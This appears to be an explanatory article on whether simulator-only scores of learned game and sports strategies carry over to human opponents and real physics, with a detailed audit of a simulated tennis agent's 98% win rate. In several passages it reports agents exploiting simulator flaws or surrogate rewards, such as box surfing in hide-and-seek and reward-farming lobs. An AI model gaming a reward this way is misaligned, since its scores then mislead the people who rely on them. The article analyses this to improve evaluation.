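# Can simulation-only evaluation show that a learned game or sports strategy will work against people and in the real world?

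## Simulated results and the claims drawn from them

Machine learning researchers often train a program to play a game or sport inside a simulator, a second program that imitates the game, and then report its score there. They have done this with board games, video games, table-tennis robots and models of tennis tactics. *Simulation-only evaluation* scores a program only inside a simulator, with no human opponent and no physical trial. It is quick and inexpensive, and the scores can be very high. Whether a high score means that the program would beat a person or cope with a real ball depends on how the simulator differs from the real game and on the claim the score is meant to support.

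### A simulated ball game and its parts

The video game Pong, released in 1972, is simple enough to describe in full. Two players each slide a paddle up and down their own side of the screen to hit a ball back and forth. When a player misses the ball, the opponent scores a point, and the first to 21 points wins.

A simulator of Pong keeps track of the ball and the paddles, takes in a player's move, and works out where everything will be a fraction of a second later. Researchers call the playing program an agent. Its *policy* is the learned rule that maps what it observes (here, the picture on the screen) to what it does (move up, move down, stay put). Nobody writes this rule by hand. The agent starts out moving at random, and after each move the simulator returns a number, the *reward*: +1 if the ball has just gone past the other paddle, −1 if it has gone past the agent's own, 0 otherwise.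 Over millions of moves a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever led to more reward. The method is reinforcement learning, and its aim is to find the policy π with the largest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moves, E is the average over many games, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, the return from a game of Pong is points won minus points lost, which ranges from −21 to 21.

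*Win rate*, the share of games won, can rank policies differently from average return. A policy that wins every game 21–19 has a win rate of 100% and an average return of 2. One that wins half its games 21–0 and loses the others 19–21 has a win rate of 50% and an average return of 9.5. Which policy is better depends on the measure, so a reported score means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

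A simulator of a two-player game also needs an *opponent model*, the part that simulates the other player, and it can be very crude. In the Atari console version of Pong, a standard test in the field, the opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below. Designers can also fit an opponent model to records of human play, or use *self-play*, in which a policy trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess that way. Self-play supplies an opponent that improves along with the agent, but a policy can do well against its copies and still have high exploitability, meaning that it loses badly to the best possible counter-strategy.

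An agent's score in simulated Pong can depend heavily on how its opponent behaves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on the ordinary game and made the opponent stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent. This should make the game easier, if it has any effect. But the average score of an agent trained with DQN, a widely used algorithm, fell from 19 to −15, roughly the difference between winning 21–2 and losing 6–21. The built-in opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good clue to the height of the ball, and the agents had learned to use the paddle's position. The score of 19 is therefore an accurate measure of play against that particular opponent. Human volunteers, after a few minutes' practice on the original games, improved on 13 of the 15 altered games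 they were given, including Pong.

### Why people test in simulation

Speed is the most obvious reason to use a simulator. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) ran one learning algorithm on Breakout, a one-player game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Ten million training steps took 0.3 days in the simulator. The same training took 19.1 days when the agent received the screen image through a camera and sent key presses through an electronic device that imitates a keyboard.

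Cost and safety matter more when the strategy runs on a physical robot. A learning robot tries many bad moves before it finds good ones, and a simulated arm can hit the table a million times without damage or injury. Simulators also allow exact repetition, which real robots do not, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. An experimenter can give two policies the same serves and the same random disturbances, so luck cannot account for the difference between their scores.

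A learning algorithm exploits anything that earns reward in the simulator, including the simulator's mistakes. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, describes the resulting optimism mathematically as "simulation optimization bias". On average, a policy scores higher in the simulated worlds where it trained than in a new world, even one from the same family. The gap shrinks as the number of training worlds grows.

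### The reality gap

Roboticists ran into the problem early. In 1992 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, warned of "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail on real ones. Three years later Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, at the University of Sussex, put a name to it in the title of a paper, *Noise and The Reality Gap*. (The review by Muratore and colleagues credits the phrase to a paper from 2010, but the 1995 title already has it.)

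The Sussex team built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, from careful measurements of its motors and sensors. In the simulator, they used artificial evolution, a trial-and-error search over many generations, to produce controllers for avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. They did five runs for each task at each of three levels of random noise: none, the level measured on the robot, and double that level. They then loaded the resulting controllers onto the real robot and marked out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. Noise at the measured level gave the best match, averaging 8.0 for obstacles and 7.8 for the lamp, compared with 6.2 and 5.6 for no noise and 6.8 and 5.4 for double noise. The marks were the team's own subjective judgements of a handful of runs, so the size of the differences is not very reliable.

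The individual failures are more informative. One controller from the noise-free simulator scored well by turning exactly ninety degrees each time and circling the arena endlessly. The real Khepera never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit, and it hit things because the controller did not use the sensors on one side. Too much noise also caused failures. A lamp-seeking controller from the double-noise simulator depended on random jolts to drive it forward, and on the real robot it mostly jittered on the spot.

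### Two gaps between a simulated score and the world

"Reality gap" has since been used for two different things, which Aljalbout and colleagues separate. They use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments, and "performance gap" for the resulting difference in a given policy's performance, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. A simulator can have many errors that don't affect a particular policy, but even a small error can ruin a policy that depends on it, as the ninety-degree turn shows. The performance gap is what matters when interpreting a score, and in games and sports it has two main sources.

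The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference in a policy's performance caused by physics, sensing and timing that the simulator gets wrong. Breakout isolates this gap because the game has no opponent. Zhou and colleagues put scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player. Their simulator-trained agent scored 11.6 in the simulator and 0.02 when it played through the camera and the emulated keyboard. Most of the drop came from the camera image, since the agent scored only 0.006 with the camera even when the game paused for each move, as it does in the simulator. The image was a little blurred, dim and distorted, but a person could still have played from it. An agent that trained through the camera and keyboard from the start reached 0.49, so the task was feasible. The experiment is useful because the score collapsed even though the rules of the game stayed the same, but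 it covers only one game and one algorithm, and many simulator-trained robots do far better.

The *sim-to-human gap* is the difference in performance caused by people playing differently from the simulated opponents or partners. Simulated people usually have only preset movements and basic reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit wrong assumptions about how people behave. In *i-Sim2Real*, an early attempt to deal with this in a robot, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm to keep up table-tennis rallies with amateur players. Their model of a player was sixteen numbers: the lowest and highest values of the ball's starting position, starting velocity and landing point. Earlier projects had alternated between simulator and robot to correct the simulator's physics, and this team did so to correct its model of the player. The team needed that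 model to train the robot, but people play differently depending on how the robot plays, so the team couldn't record their play until the robot was good enough to play with. The same gap appears outside games, where *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses the term "behavioral gap" for the ways in which language models posing as customers differ from real customers.

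Which gap matters depends on the game. A chess program faces only the sim-to-human gap, because a short program can simulate the rules exactly and the only uncertainty is how well the policy does against human players. A robot that returns balls from a launcher faces only the sim-to-real gap, because the launcher has no tactics but the simulated bounce, spin, camera delay and motors have to match the real ones. A robot that plays table tennis against a person faces both gaps.

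Let V(world, opponent) be a policy's average score in a given world against a given opponent. The total shortfall is V(simulator, model) − V(reality, person), and it splits exactly into two parts:

sim-to-human gap = V(simulator, model) − V(simulator, person)

sim-to-real gap = V(simulator, person) − V(reality, person)

For the chess program, the sim-to-real gap is zero. For the table-tennis robot, V(simulator, person) is hard to measure because a person would have to play inside the simulator. An experimenter can instead measure the gaps in the other order, by testing the real robot against a launcher that reproduces the simulated shots, but this may not give the same two numbers. People hit different shots at a slow robot than at a quick one, so errors in the simulated physics change how the person plays, and the two gaps affect each other.

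### Five claims that a simulated score may have to support

A score of 19 at Pong can serve as evidence for very different statements. They run here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it asserts about a Pong policy | What the simulated score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator claim | It beats this opponent model in this simulator | Luck, if the games were few |
| Ranking claim | It is better than another policy, outside the simulator as well as in it | Whether the simulator's errors flatter one policy more than the other |
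| Digital-play claim | It beats people at the same video game | The sim-to-human gap |
| Physical-play claim | A robot that runs it beats people with a real ball | Both gaps |
| Coaching claim | People who adopt its tactics win more | Both gaps, and whether people can carry out the tactics |

The simulator claim needs only enough games and an honest count. The ranking claim needs more, though less than it may seem, because a simulator can be badly wrong about how well two policies will do and still right about which is better. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), researchers ran five policies for a small robot arm in simulation and on the real arm, with matched starting positions, and got the same order both times. If simulation carried no information, an exact match among five would occur by chance once in 120 tries. However, the margins of error on each policy were wide, and the team treats the result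 as evidence about order only. In Pong, one change to the opponent model reversed the ranking of two agents that Blüml and colleagues tested, which used different algorithms, DQN and IMPALA. Against the ordinary opponent, DQN scored 19 and IMPALA scored 9. Against an opponent that stands still, DQN scored −15 and IMPALA scored 6.

A claim about digital play can be checked by having people play the same game, provided they play under the same conditions as the agent. The usual Breakout simulator halts after every frame until the agent has chosen its move, but a human player gets no such pause. A score of 11.6 on a human scale therefore compares an agent that has unlimited time to choose each move with people who must react in real time, and some of the agent's apparent superiority may come from that extra time.

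For a long time, researchers could not support claims about physical play in fast sports. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* that Sony AI's robot Ace beat eight of the nine professionals it played in spring 2026, including Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist. Such matches settle these claims directly, whatever the simulated score.

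The coaching claim comes last because it needs the most support beyond the score. A later claim does not always include the earlier ones, though. A robot can beat people with shots that no human arm could play, which makes it a poor coach, and good advice can come from a model that would lose to the athlete it advises. For the coaching claim to hold, the tactic must work for a human body against human opponents who notice and adjust. The Pong agents scored 19 points a game by watching the other paddle instead of the ball, which would be terrible advice for a person. In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, Mohan (2025) reports a simulated tennis agent that won at least 98% of its matches against an opponent model of middling skill, but says that coaching uses must wait for better-designed rewards.

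## Stating the claim exactly: a tennis agent that wins 98% of its simulated matches

The tennis agent that won 98% of its simulated matches is a good case to practise on because Mohan, an independent researcher, published nearly all of the simulator's numbers, so anyone with a calculator can check where the score comes from. Much of it comes from a table of probabilities that favours the agent whatever it does, and most of the rest comes from tennis scoring.

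### Ten shots and a skill number

At each turn in Mohan's simulator, the agent chooses among three kinds of serve, three kinds of return or, later in the point, four kinds of rally shot. The simulator doesn't model the ball or the court. It randomly decides whether the agent wins the point, loses it or gets another turn, with chances that depend on the shot. For a hard, flat serve out wide, the chances are 42% for winning the point, 13% for losing it and 45% for another turn. For a blocked return, in which a player just puts the racket in the way and sends the ball back safely, they are 9%, 6% and 85%.

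The opponent has no such list. It is a skill number between 0.35 and 0.60, and it works by multiplying the agent's chance of winning the point with each shot by

1 − 0.5 × (skill − 0.5)

At an opponent skill of 0.50, which Mohan calls balanced, the multiplier is 1, so the opponent has no effect on the calculation. At 0.55, it reduces the agent's chances of winning by 2.5%. Higher skill also raises the agent's error rate, but the paper gives no formula for that. Smaller multipliers account for tiredness, tense scores and long rallies. Nothing in the simulator responds to patterns in the agent's play, so the agent can keep hitting the same shot without penalty.

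Mohan trained the agent with a refined version of DQN over 1,500 matches, while raising the opponent's skill from 0.40 to 0.50. This took 72 minutes on an ordinary computer. The trained agent then won all 50 of its test matches at each opponent skill level from 0.35 to 0.50, and 49 of 50 at 0.55. Winning 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true win rate as low as about 94%, so the best figure comes from a longer test, in which the agent won 98.2% of 500 matches at 0.50. That result puts the true rate between about 96.6% and 99.1%.

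One trained policy won 491 of 500 best-of-three-set matches against a fixed probability model, at the skill level on which it had finished training. Each of these details limits the claim. More than twenty training runs failed before this one worked, and selecting the successful run can inflate its score. A match can also end early, because the simulator stops play after 750 of the agent's decisions and gives the win to whoever is ahead.

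### Why the agent lobs

The agent blocks about 94% of its returns. In rallies it mostly hits defensive lobs, high balls that give a player time to recover. Mohan compares this with rough figures for professional men, compiled from match statistics and broadcasts. Professionals block 20–30% of returns, and the difference in rallies is just as large.

| Rally shot | Wins / loses / continues | Chance of winning the point if repeated | Expected reward per rally | Agent's use | Professionals (approximate) |
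|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive lob | 6% / 5% / 89% | 54.5% | 0.50 | 60–64% | 5–15% |
| Aggressive groundstroke | 16% / 15% / 69% | 51.6% | 0.45 | 29–32% | 35–55% |
| Neutral groundstroke | 9% / 7% / 84% | 56.3% | 0.39 | 7–8% | 30–50% |
| Approach to the net | 14% / 13% / 73% | 51.9% | 0.17 | 0.3–1% | 15–25% |

The third and fourth columns follow from the second. Suppose the agent plays the same shot at every turn until the rally ends. Each turn has a chance w of winning the point, l of losing it and c of continuing, so the chance of eventually winning the point is w/(w + l). For the lob, that is 6/11. Every shot in the table is more likely to win the point than to lose it.

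The reward takes one more step. A won point earns 1, a lost point costs 1, and each turn that keeps the rally alive earns 0.05. The aggressive groundstroke has special terms: 0.4 extra when it wins the point, and 0.2 off the penalty when it loses. If W and L are the rewards for winning and losing, the expected reward E from a rally satisfies

E = wW + lL + c(0.05 + E)

because a rally that continues pays 0.05 and leaves the agent where it started. Solving for E gives

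E = (wW + lL + 0.05c) / (1 − c)

The four sums are then:

- Lob: (0.06 − 0.05 + 0.0445) / 0.11 = 0.50
- Aggressive: (0.16 × 1.4 − 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.0345) / 0.31 = 0.45
- Neutral: (0.09 − 0.07 + 0.042) / 0.16 = 0.39
- Net approach: (0.14 − 0.13 + 0.0365) / 0.27 = 0.17

The agent uses the shots in this order. About 0.40 of the lob's 0.50 comes from the small rewards for keeping the ball in play, and only 0.09 from winning more points than it loses. The aggressive shot ranks second because of its special terms, without which its total would be 0.14. Another bonus, 0.4 for winning a rally of more than six shots, adds about 0.11 to the lob's total and doesn't change the order, though the aggressive and neutral shots end up almost level.

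The same method explains the blocked returns. If the agent lobs once the rally begins, a blocked return is worth 0.49, an aggressive one 0.47 and a neutral one 0.45.

The neutral groundstroke is the best of the four shots at winning the point, but the agent hardly uses it. Mohan added the 0.05 rewards because points took so many shots to finish that the agent struggled to learn from the result alone. These rewards are a *surrogate objective*, a measurable goal used in training in place of the true one. This one rewards long rallies, and a rally of only lobs lasts nine of the agent's own shots on average. Real points are usually much shorter. In *Match analysis and probability of winning a point in elite men's singles*, which covers Grand Slam matches from 2021, 65% of points on clay, 69% on hard courts and 77% on grass were short rallies.

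These calculations value a reward the same whenever it arrives, but training used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, which takes 1% off a reward for every decision the agent has to wait. This favors quick points, since they bring the next point forward. The agent earns about 82 in reward over an average match of 537 decisions, or 0.15 per decision, so in mid-match its future rewards are worth roughly 0.15/(1 − 0.99) = 15. With discounting included, the aggressive shot beats the lob by about 0.8, so an agent that had fully mastered its stated objective would attack.

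The reward explains the lobbing only in part. The paper attributes the lobbing partly to a reward function that punishes lost points more than it rewards won ones. An early version subtracted 5 for a lost point, but in the published equations a loss subtracts at most 1 and a win adds 1 plus bonuses. Mohan also suggests that the network's confidence in low-risk shots grew because their results vary less, which is plausible but untested.

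### How tennis scoring magnifies an error

At a skill of 0.50, the agent won 65.0% of points on its own serve and 52.6% on the opponent's. The scoring system turns these seemingly modest advantages into wins in 98.2% of matches.

A tennis match consists of sets, a set of games and a game of points. One player serves for a whole game. Winning a game on one's own serve is a *hold*, and winning one on the opponent's serve is a *break*. Peña, Das and Wu (2026), in *Game, Set, Match*, derive the chances at each level on the assumption that a player's chance of winning a point on serve stays the same throughout and that no point affects the next. If p is a player's chance of winning each point of a game and q = 1 − p, the chance of winning the game is

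G(p) = p⁴(1 + 4q + 10q²) + 20p³q³ × p²/(p² + q²)

The first term covers games in which the player reaches four points while the opponent has none, one or two. The second covers games that reach three points each, after which a player must get two points ahead to win. The agent holds serve with probability G(0.65) = 0.647 + 0.235 × 0.775 = 0.83 and breaks serve with probability G(0.526) = 0.394 + 0.310 × 0.552 = 0.56.

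The first player to win six games with a lead of two wins the set, and a tie-break settles it at six games each. The calculation is simpler if we assume the players always play ten games, five on each serve, even if the set is already over. The agent wins at least six of the ten with probability 0.856. It wins exactly five with probability 0.103, and from five games each it wins the set 82% of the time. Its chance of winning the set is therefore 0.856 + 0.103 × 0.82 = 0.94. If S is that chance, the chance of winning two sets out of three is S²(3 − 2S), or 99%. The measured 98.2% is close to that, so the published point percentages and win rate are consistent.

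Now suppose that the simulator flatters the agent by a fixed amount on every point.

| Points won on serve / on return | Holds | Breaks | Sets won | Best-of-three matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65.0% / 52.6% (reported) | 83% | 56% | 94% | 99% |
| 60.0% / 47.6% | 74% | 44% | 75% | 84% |
| 55.0% / 42.6% | 62% | 32% | 42% | 38% |

If the simulator overestimates the agent's points won by ten in every hundred, an agent that looks nearly certain to win a match is actually the underdog. The first five points of error lower its match win rate by only 15 percentage points, and the next five lower it by 46. This is because the match win rate changes little with the quality of play near the top of its range and a lot near the middle. Simulating more matches doesn't help, because the error biases every point in the same direction.

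Any format with many points turns a small edge per point into a larger edge per match. *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis* (Martín, Martínez and Buldú, 2026) shows that for two nearly equal players, the match win rate rises with the point win rate at a slope of about √(2N/π), where N is the number of points in a typical match. The formula treats a match as a contest won by whoever takes more points. A single point decides such a contest only when the other points split evenly. The chance of an even split falls as N grows, but more slowly than N rises, so the slope increases with N. In five-set tennis the slope is 13.4, so winning one more point in a hundred adds about 13 percentage points to the chance of winning the match. In table tennis over five games the slope is 7.3. The same simulator error in the point win rate therefore causes a larger error in the match win rate for tennis than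 for table tennis.

Real points are nearly independent. Martín and colleagues looked at 96,826 matches on the men's tour from 1991 to 2025 and found that the player who scored fewer points won the match 4.7% of the time. If points were independent, the figure would be 4.0%, and most of the difference disappears once the calculation includes the serve.

Statistics from the men's tour help show how large an error is realistic. *Sinner makes ATP history with unmatched statistical double in 2025* (Coombe, 2025) reports that Jannik Sinner led the tour that year with 92% of service games held and 32.6% of return games won. The simulated agent holds serve less often than Sinner but breaks far more often, at 56%. Taking ten points off its return lowers its break rate to 32%, about the level of the best returner in the world, so an error of that size on return is quite believable. Sinner's rates come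 from matches against other professionals, so the comparison shows only how far the simulated opponent falls short of a professional. There is less reason to expect a ten-point error on serve, where the middle row of the table may be more accurate.

Roger Federer, one of the most successful players in history, won 54.1% of his points and 81.7% of his matches in the records that Martín and colleagues used. The agent wins nearly 59% of points against an opponent described as balanced. A player who won 54% of points in every match should win 86% of three-set matches and 91% of five-set matches. Federer won fewer because his opponents varied widely in strength, and extra points against a weak player don't make up for missing points against a strong one. The agent played all 500 matches against one opponent at a fixed level, so even if its average share of points were realistic, its match record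 would look better than a record against varied opponents.

### What the tables leave unexplained

If every shot favours the agent, an agent that chose its shots at random should do well too. In the base table, the average rally shot wins the point 11.25% of the time and loses it 10% of the time, so an agent choosing at random wins 53% of rallies. The average serve wins outright 36.7% of the time and leads to a rally 52.3% of the time, so the agent wins 0.367 + 0.523 × 0.53 = 64% of points on serve. The same calculation gives 54% of points on return.

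The trained agent won 65.0% and 52.6% of points. If these numbers are right, it learned nothing about winning points from 1,500 matches of training, and an agent making random choices would win about 99% of matches.

The word "balanced" is also hard to defend. When two players are equal, the percentages of points each wins on serve and on return must add up to 100, because every point one wins on return is a point the other loses on serve. For random play, they add up to 118.

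But other results in the paper contradict this. An earlier agent, which Mohan trained with plain DQN, lost 99 of 100 test matches against the same opponent at a skill of 0.50. Three-quarters of its decisions were lobs. According to the table, lobbing wins 54.5% of rallies, and still 52% after the simulator's reductions for tense scores and very long rallies. A player who loses 99 matches in 100 would win only about 41% of points. Similarly, agents that trained against the 0.50 opponent from the start won 15% of their matches, and random play at the beginning of training earned a reward of about zero.

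The published table and these failures can't both describe the same program unless the code contains something the paper omits. The early agent may have played in an older version of the simulator. Mohan found that even a random policy won 65% of points on serve in the first version, considered this a fault that invalidated the learned strategies, and rewrote the simulator. Yet a random policy still wins 64% with the published table. According to the paper, the table also produces the 74% of points won on serve in professional tennis, but the most any agent can win with it is 67%, by serving flat and wide and then hitting neutral groundstrokes.

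The 98.2% may be an accurate record of what the program did, but a reader cannot tell how much of it to credit to learning. Running 500 matches with random choices would settle the question, and at the training speed Mohan reports, this would take under half an hour.

### Which of the five claims it supports

The result supports the simulator claim, for which five hundred matches are plenty.

The simulated win rates give very little support to the claim that the final agent ranks above the plain DQN agent. The final agent won 98% of its matches and the plain DQN agent won 1%, but both scores come from the simulator, and nobody has compared the agents anywhere else. The contradiction with the published table also makes it unclear whether the two agents played the same game.

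The claim about digital play hardly applies, since the simulation is not a video game that a person could play. A human contestant would choose "lob" or "net approach" from the same menu as the agent and wait for the same random draw, which would test how well they judge probabilities rather than anything to do with tennis.

There is no evidence that the agent's strategy would work in physical play. The simulator does not model ball flight, spin, footwork or court surface, and it divides each player's position into only three zones.

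The coaching claim is the weakest, because a coach would try to correct habits like the agent's. Mohan says the agent's tactics would fail against human opponents who adapt. He also writes, "We make no claims about real-world tennis performance or human-level play", and warns that "simulation-only evaluation can be misleading without real-world validation".

The same paper also encourages a stronger reading by comparing the agent's 65% on serve and 52.6% on return with typical amateur figures of 55–60% and 40–45%, and concluding that the agent exceeds them. But the amateur figures come from matches against other amateurs, while the agent's come from a simulation whose probability table gave it the better odds on every shot.

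## Checking the simulator: how errors in rules and physics reach the score

Mohan's tennis simulator has no ball and no court, so almost anything in it may be wrong. Simulators of chess, Go and poker are exact. Poker involves chance, but the probabilities of a shuffled deck are known and a computer can deal from it fairly. A video game is its own simulator as long as the agent plays the same program that people play, including its bugs.

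An exact simulator's physics match those of the real game, but a reader still has to check that the agent played with the same version of the rules and the same timing as people do, which the Breakout agent did not.

Simulators of physical games only approximate a ball's flight, its contact with a racket, the response of motors, the delay of a camera and sometimes a player's fatigue. The review by Muratore and colleagues traces their errors to effects that the designers left out, wrong values for quantities such as mass, and the calculation of motion in small time steps. It also cites a 2019 study that compared five physics engines, the general-purpose programs that calculate how objects move and collide, with a real robot. The engines reproduced the robot's own movements accurately but did worse when it made dynamic contact with objects, the kind of contact that decides most points in a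 ball game.

A simulator can also be wrong about how quickly a machine's motors respond. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that plays Klask, a tabletop game in which each player moves a small striker with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. When the machine's magnet changes direction, the striker trails it by about 0.4 centimetres. The machine takes 77 milliseconds to stop from half a metre per second and another 111 to reach the same speed in the opposite direction. A simulated striker that responded instantly would reach some balls almost a fifth of a second before the real one.

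### How far a small error can move a score

The *simulation lemma*, which the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how much a simulator's errors can change a policy's score. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V(s) is a policy's expected return in the real game from situation s, and V̂(s) is the same policy's expected return in the simulator. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). ε_R is the largest difference between the real and simulated rewards in any situation. ε_T is the largest total difference between the real and simulated probabilities of what happens next, where the total for each situation is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible outcomes.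 If 60% of serves land in bounds in reality and 61% do in the simulator, the probabilities of landing in and landing out each differ by 0.01, so the total is 0.02. Half of that total, 1%, is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong outcome, and half of ε_T is the largest such share in any situation.

Now set γ to 0.99, a common choice and the one Mohan used. The highest possible return is 100. Suppose that the simulated rewards are exactly right and that the simulator never misplaces more than 1% of the probability at any step. The bound is then

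0.99 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.01²) = 99

A policy that earns 80 in the simulator is guaranteed to earn at least −19 in reality, but this guarantee adds no information because rewards can't be negative.

Part of the trouble is the way the lemma adds up errors. It charges a fresh 1% at every step, so after a hundred steps it has misplaced all the probability there is, and it keeps going. Lobel and Parr instead follow the share of probability on which the simulator and reality still agree. After t steps this is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which leads to a smaller bound:

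1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

| Probability misplaced at each step | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The smaller bound is still half the scale for a 1% error, and nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the errors. Lobel and Parr prove this with two worlds that differ as much as the bound permits. One gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other does the same, except that each step has a small chance of leading to a state that gives no reward from then on. For example, a simulated robot might never jam, while the real one has a 1% chance of jamming permanently on each move. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore concludes that progress has to come from training simulators towards a better objective.

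The same reasoning applies to win rates. Mohan's matches lasted 537 decisions on average. If a simulator put 0.1% of the probability on the wrong outcomes at each decision, it would have at least a 0.999⁵³⁷ = 0.58 chance of still agreeing with reality at the end of a match of that length. The simulated win rate could therefore be wrong by up to 42 percentage points.

There is also no practical way to find ε_T for a real court, because it is the worst error over all situations, including those that nobody has measured. Nor does ε_T reflect how close the simulated outcome is to the real one. If a real ball always lands one millimetre from where the simulated ball always lands, the two outcome distributions don't overlap, and ε_T takes its maximum value of 2. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the lemma that measures errors as distances instead. It multiplies the largest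 distance between the real and simulated outcomes of a step by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 here, and by the most that a unit of distance can change the expected return. That last factor is very large in tennis, where a millimetre at the top of the net can decide the point.

### Agents that find the flaw

The lemma's bound describes the worst case. Training makes bad cases much more likely, because learning algorithms exploit a simulator's mistakes.

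The best-known example comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), an OpenAI study that simulated hide-and-seek between two teams in a yard with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned 1 when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. The agents learned by self-play and could grab objects and lock them in place, but they received no reward for doing so.

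After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the far edge of the yard before building, and the researchers thought this was the last strategy they would see. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the yard to the shelter.

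This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they were off the ground. An agent standing on a box and gripping it could push itself along and take the box with it, as if a person could move a cart by standing in it and pushing on the handle. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything, a defence they needed only because of this flaw.

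The trade site Packt Hub lists other tricks from the same project. Hiders exploited the contact physics to get ramps out of the yard, and seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle to launch themselves into the air. OpenAI's team wrote in *Emergent tool use*, a web page about the project, that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

This behaviour does not make the hide-and-seek scores wrong, because the game was only meant to be played in simulation, but it would invalidate a claim about a robot. The win rate would not reveal the problem, because a seeker that surfs wins more often, so someone has to watch the games. Flaws in a simulator may also go unnoticed until late in training. Box surfing appeared only after hundreds of millions of games, long after the researchers believed they understood what their agents could do.

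### Why the best simulated policy is overrated

Even without a flaw as obvious as box surfing, a policy chosen for its simulated score is subject to simulation optimisation bias, which Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define as

b = E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine a policy. Ĵₙ(θ) is the policy's average return over n simulators with randomly drawn physics, and J(θ) is its average over all the physics that could be drawn. The first term is the best score a researcher can expect to see, and the second is the score of the truly best policy. The bias is never negative, even if the simulators' errors average out to zero, because taking the maximum favours policies whose errors happen to raise their scores. In the paper's example, a person is about to be shot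 from a catapult on either Mars or Venus, wants the lowest possible flight, and can adjust only the spring. With 30 random draws of the planet, the setting that scores best appears to be about 0.9 metres better than the truly best setting is.

Suppose that 20 finished policies would each win 50% of their real matches, and that the simulator misjudges each win rate by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best simulated win rate will average 50 + 1.87 × 5 = 59.3%.

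Running more simulated matches removes only the error that comes from luck. With 100 matches per policy, luck adds an error of about 5 points to each score, and the best score averages 63%. With 10,000 matches, luck adds almost no error, but the best score still averages 59.4%. A researcher who included the statistical margin of error would report 59.4% plus or minus 1 point for a policy that really wins half its matches.

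Choosing the top scorer still helps if the policies' true win rates also vary. If they vary with the same standard deviation of 5 points, the winner will average 63% in the simulator and 57% in reality, so about half of its apparent lead is real. Errors that all the policies share shift every score equally and don't add to this bias. Comparing more policies does increase it. The best of a thousand equal policies, instead of 20, would average 66% in the simulator. A training run in effect compares far more than a thousand, although similar policies have similar errors.

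### Fitting the physics and randomising it

The most direct remedy is system identification, in which engineers record how the real robot and ball move, then choose simulated masses, friction and delays that reproduce the recordings. Skipping a measurement can make the simulated score too high. In *SO-101 Bench*, every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The researchers attributed the poor real results on one group of tasks largely to a plastic bin that was far lighter than its simulated copy, so the arm easily knocked it out of place.

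Fitting can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out. It also produces a single simulator, and a policy trained there can still adapt to the simulator's remaining errors. The usual answer is *domain randomisation*. Before each simulated game, the program draws new values for parameters such as friction, mass and motor delay from ranges the designer has chosen, so that the policy does not depend on one setting. Training maximises the average return over all the draws.

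Muratore, Gienger and Peters compared the two approaches on a plate that tilts to bring a ball to its centre and on a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator, with the manufacturer's figures for the physics, solved both tasks in that simulator, but on the real devices they failed in all but two trials with the plate and in every trial with the cart. Policies trained with randomisation succeeded in most cases. This is good evidence that training in a single simulator is risky, but using the manufacturer's figures is a weak form of fitting, and careful measurement might have worked better.

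Designers mostly choose the ranges by trial and judgement. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy may still depend on the simulator's errors. If they are too wide, training fails or produces an overly cautious policy. In the same experiments, a method that trained on the worst draws performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better with low friction. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) adjusts the ranges using policies' returns on the real system. This makes the ranges less arbitrary, but the result no longer comes from simulation alone.

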